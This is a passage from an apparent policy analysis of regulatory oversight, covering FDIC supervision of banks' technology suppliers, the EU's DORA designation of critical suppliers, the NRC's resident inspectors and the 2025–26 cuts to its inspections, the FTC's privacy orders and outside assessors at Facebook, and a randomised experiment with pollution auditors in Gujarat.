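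Any formula for ranking suppliers by risk requires somebody to decide how much each factor should count. But once the agencies have written the weights down, they must apply them to every supplier or explain the exception, and an auditor can check whether they did. In May 2025 the agencies still had to approve the definitions of the risk tiers, finish the documentation, collect more data on volumes and agree how to work together. FDIC OIG warned that until they had done so, the FDIC could not be sure that examiners were focusing on the suppliers that posed the greatest risk.

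### Two measures of success

A better ranking would improve the choice of suppliers to examine, but it would not show whether examinations made suppliers more reliable. The FDIC's 45-day target doesn't show this either, because it measures how quickly staff send a document. A measure of outcomes would have to track what happens at the suppliers or their client banks. Here are two examples, with invented targets.

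When examiners recheck serious concerns at significant suppliers within 24 months of closing them, no more than 5% have returned.

Suppose examiners close 80 concerns in a year, recheck 60 of them and find that nine have returned. The rate is 9 ÷ 60, or 15%, which misses the target. Dividing by all 80 would give 11%, but would count the 20 unchecked repairs as successes. The FDIC would also have to publish the number of checks, since an agency could otherwise improve its score by checking only the repairs it expected to hold.

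> Over three years, banks lose a quarter fewer hours in total to failures at supervised suppliers than they did over the previous three years.

A bank-hour is one bank without an essential service for one hour. A six-hour failure at a supplier with 2,000 client banks causes 12,000 bank-hours of disruption, while a two-day failure at a supplier with 30 causes 1,440. Because a single large failure could dominate the total, the measure must be averaged over several years, and even then luck will affect it. It also counts a village bank and a global bank equally, so the FDIC might want a second version weighted by assets.

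The second measure would be most useful if examiners sorted the lost hours by what they had known beforehand, because the FDIC could then see which part of its supervision to improve. If examiners had never recorded the weakness that caused a failure, they need to get better at detection. If they had recorded it and the finding was still open and overdue, they should have escalated sooner. If they had closed the finding, they had accepted a repair that did not work.

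### Whether the FDIC met its deadline

The FDIC accepted the August 2025 recommendation and expected to set goals for both tiers and be using the new ranking by March 31, 2026. FDIC OIG reported that the recommendation was still unimplemented on that date. Five days earlier, FDIC OIG (2026) had again listed the supervision of technology suppliers among the agency's main challenges.

The FDIC seems to have finished later in the year. The recommendation does not appear in the FDIC OIG's *Unimplemented Recommendations* (2026), a list dated November 1, 2026, of everything the inspector general has not yet accepted as complete. Its absence implies that the auditors closed it after March. The list does not describe completed work, so it does not show which goals the FDIC adopted or whether they resemble the two above.

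The closure does not necessarily mean that the Federal Reserve and the OCC, which usually examine the large suppliers jointly with the FDIC, are using the ranking method. The FDIC had told the auditors that it would regard the method as final once its own programme was using it.

The inspector general had also earlier accepted the FDIC's incomplete response to the 2023 recommendation on regional suppliers. The response did not define success, but the inspector general's auditors found that it addressed the recommendation's intent, and the office reports the recommendation as closed in fiscal year 2025.

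The FDIC's record on its own computer security is another reason for caution. In September 2023 auditors told the agency to remove network accounts by the day their users left, much as examiners told the invented Larkfield Systems. That recommendation was still open in March 2026. By November it was no longer on the list of open recommendations, but the list included a new one, that the FDIC make sure its technology staff hear about dismissals in time to cut off access. The new recommendation may concern a narrower gap rather than repeat the earlier finding, but it suggests that the FDIC had not completely solved the problem of departing users when auditors last looked.

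### The European Union's critical suppliers

The European Union has put into law several things that American regulators left to their own discretion. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 17, 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to keep a register of their technology contracts and make it available to their supervisors. Regulators can therefore use these registers to compile a list of suppliers, although its accuracy depends on thousands of companies filling in the registers correctly.

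Three EU authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, jointly decide which suppliers are critical. Under Article 31, they must consider how widely a supplier's failure would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are to the financial system, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how hard the supplier would be to replace. These factors are similar to those in the American ranking method. The main differences are that the European criteria are binding and that a supplier has six weeks to contest the assessment before the authorities decide.

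The EU authorities published their first list of designated suppliers on November 18, 2025, with 19 companies including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The FDIC's auditors, by contrast, did not name the 16 large suppliers in their report. Examinations come after designation, so it is too early to tell whether the EU's oversight makes suppliers more reliable.

One of the three authorities becomes the "lead overseer" of each critical supplier, depending on which kind of financial company holds most of the assets among the supplier's customers. A joint examination team does the oversight work. Its members come from the EU authorities and the customers' national supervisors, so countries can contribute specialists who know the supplier well.

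Article 43 requires critical suppliers to pay the full cost of oversight, including the work of the joint teams, through fees proportional to their turnover. The budget can therefore grow with the number of critical suppliers without a new vote on public money. Fees could make a supervisor dependent on the companies that pay them, but the risk is smaller than with an outside assessor that a company hires itself, because a supplier cannot choose its overseer or refuse to pay. Even with this funding, the authorities may be unable to recruit people who understand how a global cloud service works.

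DORA is weakest when a supplier disagrees with its overseer. The lead overseer can demand information, inspect premises and require a report on what the supplier has done about earlier recommendations. A supplier that refuses faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with annual revenue of €100 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, or €500 million in total. But the penalty applies only to a refusal to cooperate, so a supplier that meets all these demands can still reject the overseer's recommendations without being fined.

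A supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow a recommendation or explain why it won't. If it doesn't reply, or the explanation is inadequate, the overseer makes this public. National supervisors warn the supplier's customers about the risk and expect them to deal with it. As a last resort, the supervisors can order those customers to suspend their use of the service or end their contracts.

This last power is strong, but regulators would find it hardest to use against the most important suppliers. The EU designates a supplier as critical partly because its customers cannot easily replace it. If a supervisor ordered 300 banks to leave such a supplier within a month, the order might cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. The threat is more believable when it applies to a single product that banks can replace, or when supervisors have already made banks prepare and test a plan for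 leaving. By contrast, when the weakness is in a bank itself, supervisors can issue orders directly to that bank, though they sometimes do so too late, as at SVB.

Britain gives its regulators more direct powers but has been slower to use them. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can then make rules for the services the supplier provides to financial companies, investigate the supplier and direct it to act. If the supplier breaks the rules, they can restrict or prohibit those services. The rules took effect on January 1, 2025, but apply only to designated suppliers. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained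 that the Treasury had not designated any.

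## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors and fixed thresholds

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supervises commercial nuclear power plants in the United States. It keeps at least two of its own inspectors at every operating plant and publishes a table linking the severity of a plant's problems to the agency's response. The Federal Reserve officials who supervised SVB, by contrast, had no fixed point at which they had to act.

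The table is part of the Reactor Oversight Process, which began in April 2000. According to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the previous system had a reputation for being inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque.

### How a colour becomes a response

Each plant reports performance indicators to the NRC, such as the number of unexpected reactor shutdowns ("scrams"), and inspectors examine what the indicators do not cover. The NRC colour-codes both the indicators and the inspection findings by safety significance, using Green for very low, White for low to moderate, Yellow for substantial and Red for high.

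For many findings about reactor safety, the colour depends on how much the fault raised the estimated frequency of damage to the core. An increase of less than one in a million per year is Green, up to one in 100,000 is White, up to one in 10,000 is Yellow, and anything larger is Red.

The colours then determine the plant's column in the "action matrix". The entry criteria for the first four columns come from the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025).

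| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing worse than Green | Carries out the baseline inspections that every plant receives |
| 2 | White findings or indicators | Adds a supplemental inspection of the root cause |
| 3 | One Yellow or, under the rules before 2026, three Whites in the same broad area | Adds a wider supplemental inspection |
| 4 | Several Yellows or one Red | Inspects the plant's management and safety systems in depth, and may issue orders |
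| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Does not allow the plant to operate |

Suppose that a backup diesel generator at Marsh Point, an invented plant, fails to start during a test on 3 March. Engineers discover that a relay fitted 29 days earlier is the wrong type. The plant's risk model puts the frequency of core damage at 2 in 100,000 per year with the generator working and 8 in 100,000 without it. The increase, adjusted for the time the generator was unavailable, is:

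(8 × 10⁻⁵ − 2 × 10⁻⁵) × 29/365 ≈ 4.8 × 10⁻⁶

This is a White finding, so Marsh Point moves to Column 2. If the relay had been in place for 61 days, the result would have passed 10⁻⁵ and the plant would have gone to Column 3.

Marsh Point blames the technician who picked the wrong part, and retrains him. At the supplemental inspection, the NRC's inspectors ask why the storeroom issued that part. They learn that the parts database lists the wrong relay and the right one as interchangeable, and that a second generator is due to receive the wrong one too. They leave the finding open, so the plant stays in Column 2. Marsh Point then corrects the database, checks every relay bought under the faulty entry and looks for similar errors. When the inspectors return, they test a sample of the entries, confirm that the storeroom now issues the right part, and close the finding. Marsh Point goes back to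 Column 1.

Nobody at the NRC had to argue about whether Marsh Point deserved extra attention, the kind of argument that delayed action at SVB. But staff still had to use judgement to estimate how long the generator had been unavailable and to accept the risk model's assumptions. The matrix limits officials' discretion over the response, and much of the discretion they have left is in what they record and how they grade it.

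### Uneven grading at the bottom of the scale

Before inspectors give a finding a colour, they decide whether it is "more than minor". The plant must still correct a minor problem, but the public inspection report does not list it as a finding.

The NRC's regional offices have applied this test differently. The gap between regions in the number of Green findings peaked in 2013, and in a report that September the GAO called for an analysis of the differences. In 2015 the NRC gave inspectors new guidance and training, and the gap narrowed. But the agency offered the training only once, and its effect fades as trained inspectors leave. Inconsistent screening came up repeatedly as a concern in surveys and evaluations between 2015 and 2023.

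Like the FAA's counts at Boeing, the number of Green findings depends partly on how thoroughly inspectors look. The number of faults that NRC inspectors identified themselves reached a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again as inspections recovered. The number revealed by equipment problems changed much less, which suggests that inspectors missed some faults while they were away.

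Serious findings, those above Green, are rarer, and the NRC reviews them more carefully. Its staff counted 84 from 2015 to 2024. About 65% came from events, equipment failures, follow-up work or resident inspectors' annual samples of how plants fix problems. The other 35% came from inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety.

### Who the resident inspectors are

Resident inspectors have offices at the plant and live in the surrounding community. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson’s Comments on SECY-25-0042*, calls them the agency's "eyes and ears". They observe the control room, follow maintenance, inspect safety equipment and read the problem reports that plant employees file. The industry's trade association, NEI, describes their access to the plant as "unfettered" in *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*. This is a great advantage over the FAA inspectors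 at United, who had to read safety records under the airline's supervision. Proposals to place evaluators inside AI companies aim for similar access.

New inspectors must qualify before they can inspect alone, which can take up to two years. They study the regulations and the reactor design, take courses that include work on a control room simulator, accompany experienced inspectors, and answer questions before an oral board. In September 2025 the Commission opened the job to people with a background in the physical sciences as well as engineers, and told staff to count equivalent experience, but it kept the qualification programme. Widening the pool seems sensible as long as everyone must still pass the same board.

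The Commission also let inspectors stay at one site for up to ten years instead of seven. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025) cites "continued difficulty" in filling the posts. Hanson had pointed out that the old limit made inspectors and their families move at least every seven years. Inspectors who finish a tour can now normally telework full time for up to three years instead of relocating immediately.

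A ten-year tour is twice as long as the OCC and the Federal Reserve allow in comparable roles. Inspectors who live beside a plant's employees for that long may become reluctant to criticize them. The NRC could reduce this risk by staggering tours so that one of the two inspectors is always fairly new.

Plants pay fees for inspectors' time. When a resident inspector works at another plant, the NRC bills that plant for the hours. As with the EU's fees for critical suppliers, paying does not let a plant choose its inspectors. But because the NRC bills by the hour, cutting inspection hours can save plants money, which gives the industry a direct financial interest in a smaller programme.

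### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack and corroded about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water inside.

The corrosion had developed over several years, while resident inspectors worked at the plant and the NRC considered the plant a good performer. The matrix could not help because nobody had made a finding to apply it to. The NRC graded the corrosion Red only in 2003, when the reactor had been shut down for more than a year.

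The NRC's lessons-learned task force reported in September 2002 that the agency, the plant and the industry had not properly followed up earlier experience with leaks at other reactors. The plant's owner had not given safety problems enough attention, and the NRC had not put together information it already had. Boric acid had been clogging air coolers and radiation monitor filters inside the building. Inspectors knew about some of these symptoms but did not connect them to the reactor vessel. Being at the plant every day let them see the symptoms, but they also needed to know what similar symptoms had meant at other reactors.

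The NRC's inspector general investigated a different decision. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order that would have made Davis-Besse shut down for an inspection by December 31, but they then let the plant run until mid-February. The inspector general concluded that the wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced this decision, which the NRC's chairman disputed. Either way, the matrix did not apply, because inspectors had not yet confirmed or graded any fault. Fixed thresholds offer little protection when officials only suspect a problem and must decide how hard to look for it.

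Afterwards the NRC ordered inspections of vessel lids at similar reactors and strengthened its inspection guidance and training on boric acid corrosion. In 2026 its staff recommended spending fewer hours on the boric acid review, citing survey data and industry performance. A cut of this size may be reasonable, since plants now check for this problem themselves. But *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Bradley Crowell's written vote on that year's reforms, cites Davis-Besse as evidence that individual plants can get into trouble "even with a mature industry".

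### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In the 2024 ADVANCE Act, Congress told the NRC to look for efficiencies in its inspections. In May 2025, President Trump directed it by executive order to reduce "unnecessary burdens" in the oversight process. That July, inspectors began checking the minimum number of items in each inspection procedure instead of aiming for the middle of the permitted range.

The Commission changed the matrix in January 2026. According to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), White findings now put a plant in Column 2, no matter how many there are. A White finding that the plant identifies itself no longer counts in the matrix, although inspectors must still check the repair. If Marsh Point's engineers had noticed the wrong relay during a records check, the plant could have stayed in Column 1.

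Crediting plants for finding their own faults has a clear benefit, because it gives them less reason to keep quiet. The staff estimate that plants identified about 20% of past White findings. The case for ending the accumulation of Whites is weaker. Staff noted that no plant had reached Column 3 that way since 2015, so the change was unlikely to hide declining performance. Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, answered that this could mean the rule was working. Marzano, in *Commissioner Marzano’s comments on SECY-25-0045*, thought the change premature, because the self-identification credit might already remove many Whites from the count. The record fits both a useless rule and an effective deterrent. But there was little to gain by dropping the rule, because a rule that no plant has triggered in ten years imposes almost no burden.

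In February the staff proposed much larger cuts to the baseline inspections. The hours below are annual averages for a typical site with two reactors.

| Area | Hours before | Hours proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem resolution, indicators and event follow-up | 327 | 165 |
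| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The proposal would cut total inspection hours by 38%. Staff compared current hours with the 2,165 the programme required in 2000, which makes the level before the cut look stable. Crowell objected that the figure had peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012. The proposal would cut hours by almost half from that peak.

In its *Staff Requirements* (2026) of March 25, the Commission approved the plan with two important changes. The staff had wanted to abolish the team inspection of how plants identify and resolve problems. The commissioners kept it, but only every three years and with a smaller team. They also made a larger cut than the staff had proposed to engineering inspections, in which specialists look for hidden weaknesses in design and maintenance. The staff had proposed reducing these from 280 hours a year to 175, but the Commission ordered one 175-hour inspection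 every three years, or about 58 hours a year. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) attributes the larger cut to Chairman Ho Nieh, who thought other inspections could sample engineering work when necessary.

The engineering change reduces the total to about 1,128 hours, before adding back the smaller team inspection. NEI says that more than 1,200 hours remain, which would be true only if the team inspection and any redirected work added at least 70 hours a year.

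The Commission also approved a higher threshold for recording findings. A problem now counts as more than minor only if it has had some "actual impact", such as making safety equipment inoperable. A loss of safety margin that leaves the equipment operable is minor. This should make grading more consistent and resembles the new focus on material harm in banking. But at Davis-Besse, an inspector who noticed only the boric acid deposits might have struggled to show an actual impact until somebody found the hole. The NRC's Midwestern region, which oversees Davis-Besse, formally declined to concur with the staff's proposal, and the paper records a dissent about the screening change.

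The NRC changed its security inspections in April. Every three years it tests a plant's guards with a mock attack. After the current cycle, it plans to observe an exercise the plant runs itself. The plant can already write the scenario, although the NRC selects the targets and reviews the result. Like the FAA with Boeing, the NRC is leaving more of the testing to the companies.

### Does better performance justify fewer inspections?

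The NRC's main argument is that plants have become safer. The annual number of events that could have led to core damage has fallen by about 60% since 2000. Scrams have roughly halved since the programme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. The average number of findings above Green each year has been about 70% lower since 2015 than before, although a change in security thresholds explains part of that drop. Chairman Nieh said in an NRC press release that the reforms let the agency and the industry "focus on what matters most today".

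These trends are good evidence that plants improved, but weaker evidence that they need fewer inspections, because the improvement happened while the NRC was inspecting them for 2,000 hours a year or more. The staff acknowledge that they cannot calculate exactly how many hours are needed. They also list disadvantages of inspecting less, including that inspectors may miss some hidden faults and take longer to notice the first signs of decline. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026) quotes an NRC employee who said that inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety problems.

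The staff compared procedures partly by how many findings each produced per hour. On problem resolution, for example, they reviewed 972 findings over ten years. Twelve were White, and the team inspection had identified none of them, which looks like a strong case for dropping it. Crowell replied that the team's purpose is to judge whether the plant's whole system for correcting problems works, so that small faults do not become White findings. Marzano (2026) makes a similar point about engineering inspections in *Commissioner Marzano’s Vote on SECY-26-0014*. Most of their findings are Green because the inspectors are looking for how close equipment is to failing, rather than for past failures.

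Findings per hour is a reasonable way to compare procedures that look for common faults, but it works badly for procedures that look for rare and disastrous faults. Before 2002, a procedure for examining reactor vessel lids would have produced very few findings per hour, and the NRC could have used the same reasoning to abolish it.

### Fewer people, and more work for those on site

The cuts reduce resident inspectors' baseline work by 232 hours a year at each site, but the NRC plans to have them help with engineering, security and emergency inspections that regional specialists used to handle, and step in when a plant needs extra attention. Marzano worried that this would overburden them and asked for a review of the training they would need. The Commission told staff to provide that training, along with refresher courses for all regional inspectors.

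Seven resident offices fell below 90% of their full staffing in 2025, though this was an improvement on earlier years, according to the NRC's *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (2026). The agency also missed its target for completing baseline inspections and blamed the government shutdown.

The losses across the whole agency are more worrying. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, found that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 employees in two years, mostly to voluntary retirement. Congress had given the NRC new powers to hire directly and pay more, but by July 2026 the agency had used neither. It had awarded $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people. Crowell told senators that the most experienced staff were leaving and that "interns and fellows" would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse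 DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. The proposed 2027 budget would remove another 196 full-time positions. It would also cut funding for the inspector general, the NRC's own auditor, by 24.2%, so that office would be less able to examine the effects.

The Commission wants to train some regional inspectors for licensing work as it shifts resources "from oversight to licensing". Companies are expected to apply for many new reactors, and the NRC will need skilled people to review the applications. But Crowell recalled that investigators of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had criticized the NRC for paying too much attention to licensing new plants and too little to operating ones. He also doubted that short courses could make inspectors and licensing reviewers interchangeable.

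The NRC plans to review the new engineering inspections after 24 months and to finish a wider assessment by December 2028. Two years may be too short to detect a decline. At the recent rate of 8.4 findings above Green a year, the NRC would expect about 17 in two years, but chance could easily produce anything from 9 to 25. If the true rate rose by half, the expected number would be 25, which the NRC could mistake for bad luck. Fewer inspections could also hide part of the increase, as happened with less serious findings in 2020.

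Crowell asked the staff to state by the end of 2026 which indicators they would use and what results would mean that the reforms had harmed oversight. The Commission's decision did not include this request. The Commission wrote that staff could adjust the programme again after "a significant decline in safety performance", but did not define such a decline. It has set no threshold for restoring inspections comparable to the rule that a single Red finding puts a plant in Column 4.

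## The Federal Trade Commission, Facebook and outside assessors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects American consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices. It has no equivalent of the NRC's resident inspectors. When it accuses a company of deceiving people about their privacy, the two sides often settle on a consent order, which can bind the company for 20 years and lets the FTC monitor it much as a supervisor would. However, an outside assessor hired by the company does most of the monitoring. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, has been under such an order since 2012.

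### What Facebook promised in 2012

According to the FTC, Facebook had told people they could keep their information private and then repeatedly allowed others to see it. The FTC (2012) told a member of the public who wanted a fine that it cannot seek civil penalties for this kind of deception, but can if a company later breaches an order. In its *Statement of the Commission* (2012), the FTC put the maximum penalty at $16,000 per violation and promised to monitor Facebook closely.

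The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) barred Facebook from misrepresenting how it protected users' information. It also required Facebook to get users' express consent before sharing information more widely than their settings allowed, to cut off outsiders' access to deleted information within 30 days, and to run a privacy programme "reasonably designed" to address the risks of its products.

An assessor had to examine that programme after the first 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. Facebook selected the assessor, who needed at least three years' experience in privacy. An FTC official had to approve the choice and give written reasons for any refusal. Facebook had to send the FTC the first report but could keep later ones until the agency asked for them.

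Each report had to describe Facebook's privacy controls, explain why they suited the company and met the order's requirements, and certify that they worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance". A control is a procedure, such as a privacy review before a product launch, for preventing or catching problems. The order did not ask the assessor to list gaps in the programme or to report breaches of users' privacy.

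Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). In its letter on the first assessment, Facebook (2013) said that the work involved fifteen weeks at its headquarters and more than 65 meetings, and that PwC had identified areas for improvement.

### How much rested on management's statements

PwC started from management's description of the privacy programme, although the FTC called these reports "audits", which suggests that PwC decided for itself what to investigate. MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* quotes PwC's opinion as being "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion". Facebook (2015) told the FTC that the programme consisted of nine "assertions" supported by 61 controls. PwC (2017) did not rely only on what managers said, and tested the controls by questioning staff, watching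 them work and inspecting records.

An assessor working this way can test honestly and still miss a weakness, as the auditors did in the invented Larkfield Systems example. PwC could confirm that Facebook performed its 61 controls without establishing that they were the right ones.

FTC staff read the reports and noticed that their scope was limited. In June 2015 the staff asked Facebook to have PwC verify in detail how the assessment had dealt with each company Facebook had acquired. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded it. PwC explained that it had left out affiliates that Facebook ran independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls. It also offered to speak to the FTC directly.

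The FTC asked about acquisitions again in June 2017, after the next assessment. Facebook replied that it had added a control for them in 2015 and that PwC had tested it. In its own letter, PwC confirmed only that Facebook's description of the process was consistent with PwC's report. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, obtained FTC emails about both reports and described them as evidence that staff were concerned about the scope (EPIC, 2018). Staff asked good questions, but they asked the company being assessed, and Facebook helped prepare the answers.

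### Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. About 270,000 people had installed the quiz app, which also collected information about their friends. EPIC (2018) gives the total as 87 million users.

Facebook had known about the transfer since 2015. But PwC's report on the two years to February 11, 2017, concluded that Facebook's controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". The Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018) pointed out that Facebook knew during this period that Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained the data.

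The terms of the assessment explain much of this. PwC had to judge whether controls operated, and they could all have operated as designed while a developer collected data with Facebook's permission and then passed it on against Facebook's rules. The order also did not require Facebook to report such incidents to PwC or the FTC. The redacted report does not show whether Facebook told PwC about this one.

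PwC's dependence on its client may have made it less inquisitive, but the public record does not show that PwC hid anything. The gap that worried FTC staff doesn't explain the failure either, because the quiz ran on Facebook's main service, not at an independent affiliate. The FTC could also have checked PwC's work itself if it had had enough people, because Facebook had to keep, for three years, everything PwC relied on and produce it on request.

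In July 2019 the government sued Facebook for breaching the 2012 order. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) lists three alleged breaches: misleading users about their control over their data, misleading them about what outsiders could see, and failing to maintain a privacy programme reasonably designed to address risks. PwC had repeatedly certified that programme. Facebook settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

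The government did not allege that Facebook broke its promise to obtain consent, perhaps because that promise had an exception. Facebook did not need a user's consent if a friend who could already see the information chose to share it, provided the sharing did not materially exceed the user's privacy settings. So an assessor checking Facebook against the order would have had some difficulty classifying the quiz as a violation.

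### What the 2019 settlement changed

Facebook paid $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) called this "by far the largest penalty" the government had won for the FTC. The court approved the settlement in April 2020, and two of the five FTC commissioners dissented from the new order that followed.

The new order changed the assessor's job. According to the FTC (2019), the assessor had to gather facts independently, do its own sampling and testing, and identify gaps in the programme. It could not rely primarily on management's assertions, and the order prohibited Facebook from misleading it. The FTC could now remove the assessor as well as approve it.

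A committee of independent directors now oversees privacy at Facebook. According to the FTC's fact sheet on the order, the committee meets the assessor every quarter without management present. It can remove the assessor only if the FTC agrees, so managers cannot dismiss a firm just because they dislike its findings. Mark Zuckerberg must also certify compliance every quarter and faces personal civil and criminal penalties if he certifies falsely.

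The change most relevant to Cambridge Analytica is a duty to report incidents. If an outside party obtains or uses the data of 500 or more users in violation of Facebook's terms, Facebook must send documentation to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days, according to the law firm Hunton. If this rule had existed in 2015, the FTC might have learned of the transfer more than two years earlier than it did. But the duty covers only incidents that Facebook has "verified or otherwise confirmed", so a company could delay a report by investigating slowly.

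Facebook still selects the assessor. Facebook (2021) described presenting its chosen candidate to the board committee, the FTC and the Justice Department, each of which could reject the choice.

### A more critical assessor, and a stalled response

Facebook's candidate was the consulting firm Protiviti. Its first report covered the six months from October 25, 2020, and ran to more than 230 pages, compared with 54 for PwC's 2017 report. Protiviti wrote that it had not relied primarily on assertions by Facebook's management.

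Protiviti concluded that Facebook had established the "key foundational elements" of an effective programme but found "substantial" shortfalls, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. In its covering letter, Facebook accepted three general criticisms: its privacy organisation needed to work as an independent compliance function, staff across the company needed to pay more attention to risks and controls, and the programme needed more automation.

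Protiviti was told to look for gaps and found substantial ones, whereas the earlier assessor had to certify the programme and mostly did so. This suggests that an assessor's instructions affect what it finds, but the comparison is rough because the two firms examined different programmes. The one Protiviti saw was only six months old, when weaknesses are easy to find. Michel Protti, Facebook's chief privacy officer, made the same point to MLex, describing the report as the first of many under a 20-year order.

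The public cannot judge how serious the weaknesses were, because the FTC redacted most of the detail. MLex attributes the redactions to a 2019 Supreme Court decision that broadened companies' ability to keep commercial information confidential. Some secrecy may be justified, as with the reports on banks' technology suppliers, but it prevents outsiders from telling whether the same weaknesses recur in later reports.

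In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaching the 2020 order, citing the gaps that the assessor had identified. It also alleged that Meta had misled parents about whom their children could contact in its Messenger Kids app, and had misrepresented how much private data some app developers could still obtain. Meta's lawyer told the commissioners at a hearing that the company "vigorously" disputed the allegations (FTC 2024, hearing transcript).

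The FTC proposed to stop Meta from making money from minors' data and to restrict its use of facial recognition, according to The Record's *Meta loses court bid seeking to stop FTC from reopening privacy order*. The proposal would also have barred Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no weaknesses, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. That would give Meta a strong incentive to fix any weaknesses. It would also put much more pressure on the assessor, which Meta had selected and was paying, because its findings could delay products worth billions of dollars.

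Meta and the government have since been arguing over who may change the order. Randolph (2025), writing for the appeals court, explains that the 2020 settlement had two parts, a court order and an FTC order. Meta argues that only the court can reopen the settlement. The government replied in an April 2026 filing that Meta had settled knowing that the law lets the FTC modify its own orders (summarised in MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026).

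Both positions have merit. A company has less reason to settle if the agency can rewrite the terms three years later, but an agency that cannot revise a 20-year order will end up enforcing terms written for products that no longer exist.

A district judge ruled in 2023 that he had no jurisdiction over the dispute, and the appeals court reversed him in May 2025. The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026) shows that the parties exchanged new briefs between February and May 2026, and that a separate constitutional challenge by Meta has been on hold since June 2025. *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that Meta's lawyer again told the district judge on November 12, 2026 that his court had exclusive jurisdiction. Three and a half years after the FTC made its allegations, the courts are still deciding who should hear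 them, and the 2020 terms remain in force.

### Why the FTC uses outside firms

In April 2019 the FTC's chairman, Joseph Simons, told members of Congress that the agency had about 40 full-time employees working on privacy and data security. Facebook ended that year with almost 45,000 employees. The 40 FTC employees did privacy work in general, including new investigations. The FTC's Division of Enforcement enforces consumer protection orders, and it also deals with subjects such as false advertising.

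Far fewer people work on any one order. In June 2026 the FTC listed six Justice Department lawyers on the case over the Facebook order, and three of its own on Meta's constitutional challenge. One of the six was also working on cases against Adobe, Disney and a cash-advance app.

The best argument for outside assessors is how few privacy staff the FTC has. If PwC had five people at Facebook for the fifteen weeks of the first assessment, that would be 75 weeks of work, or about 1.6 years for one employee. At that rate, examining 25 companies a year would occupy all 40 of the FTC's privacy staff, leaving them no time to investigate any others.

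A private firm can also offer salaries that attract software engineers, and move them between clients as needed. The company under the order pays the firm, so the agency does not need a larger budget. Protiviti's report shows that such a firm can produce findings that an agency is willing to act on. Because an outside firm has other clients, it depends less on the provider than the Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the FAA depend on Boeing.

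An assessor has a reason to be lenient if the client can choose somebody else next time. The effect of this is hard to measure at Facebook, because nobody knows what a completely independent assessor would have found, but economists have measured it for factories in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution and reports to the state regulator. Each plant traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that randomly assigned 473 plants to either keep this system or follow new rules.

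Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The researchers also had engineers repeat measurements at plants under the old system, to compare each auditor's reports with the engineers' results.

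Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The true figure was 59%. Even if every violation they reported was real, they missed or concealed about seven in eight violations. Many of their readings were just below the limit, which is hard to explain by carelessness.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful only where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors. Pollution from plants under the new rules also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old ones, mainly because the worst polluters cut their emissions.

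This evidence is unusually strong because chance determined which plants got the new rules, and the researchers measured actual pollution instead of relying only on the reports. It has two main limits. The researchers introduced several changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. It also concerned chimney pollution, which can be measured again, whereas two competent assessors may honestly disagree about whether a privacy programme is adequate.

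### What the Facebook orders lacked

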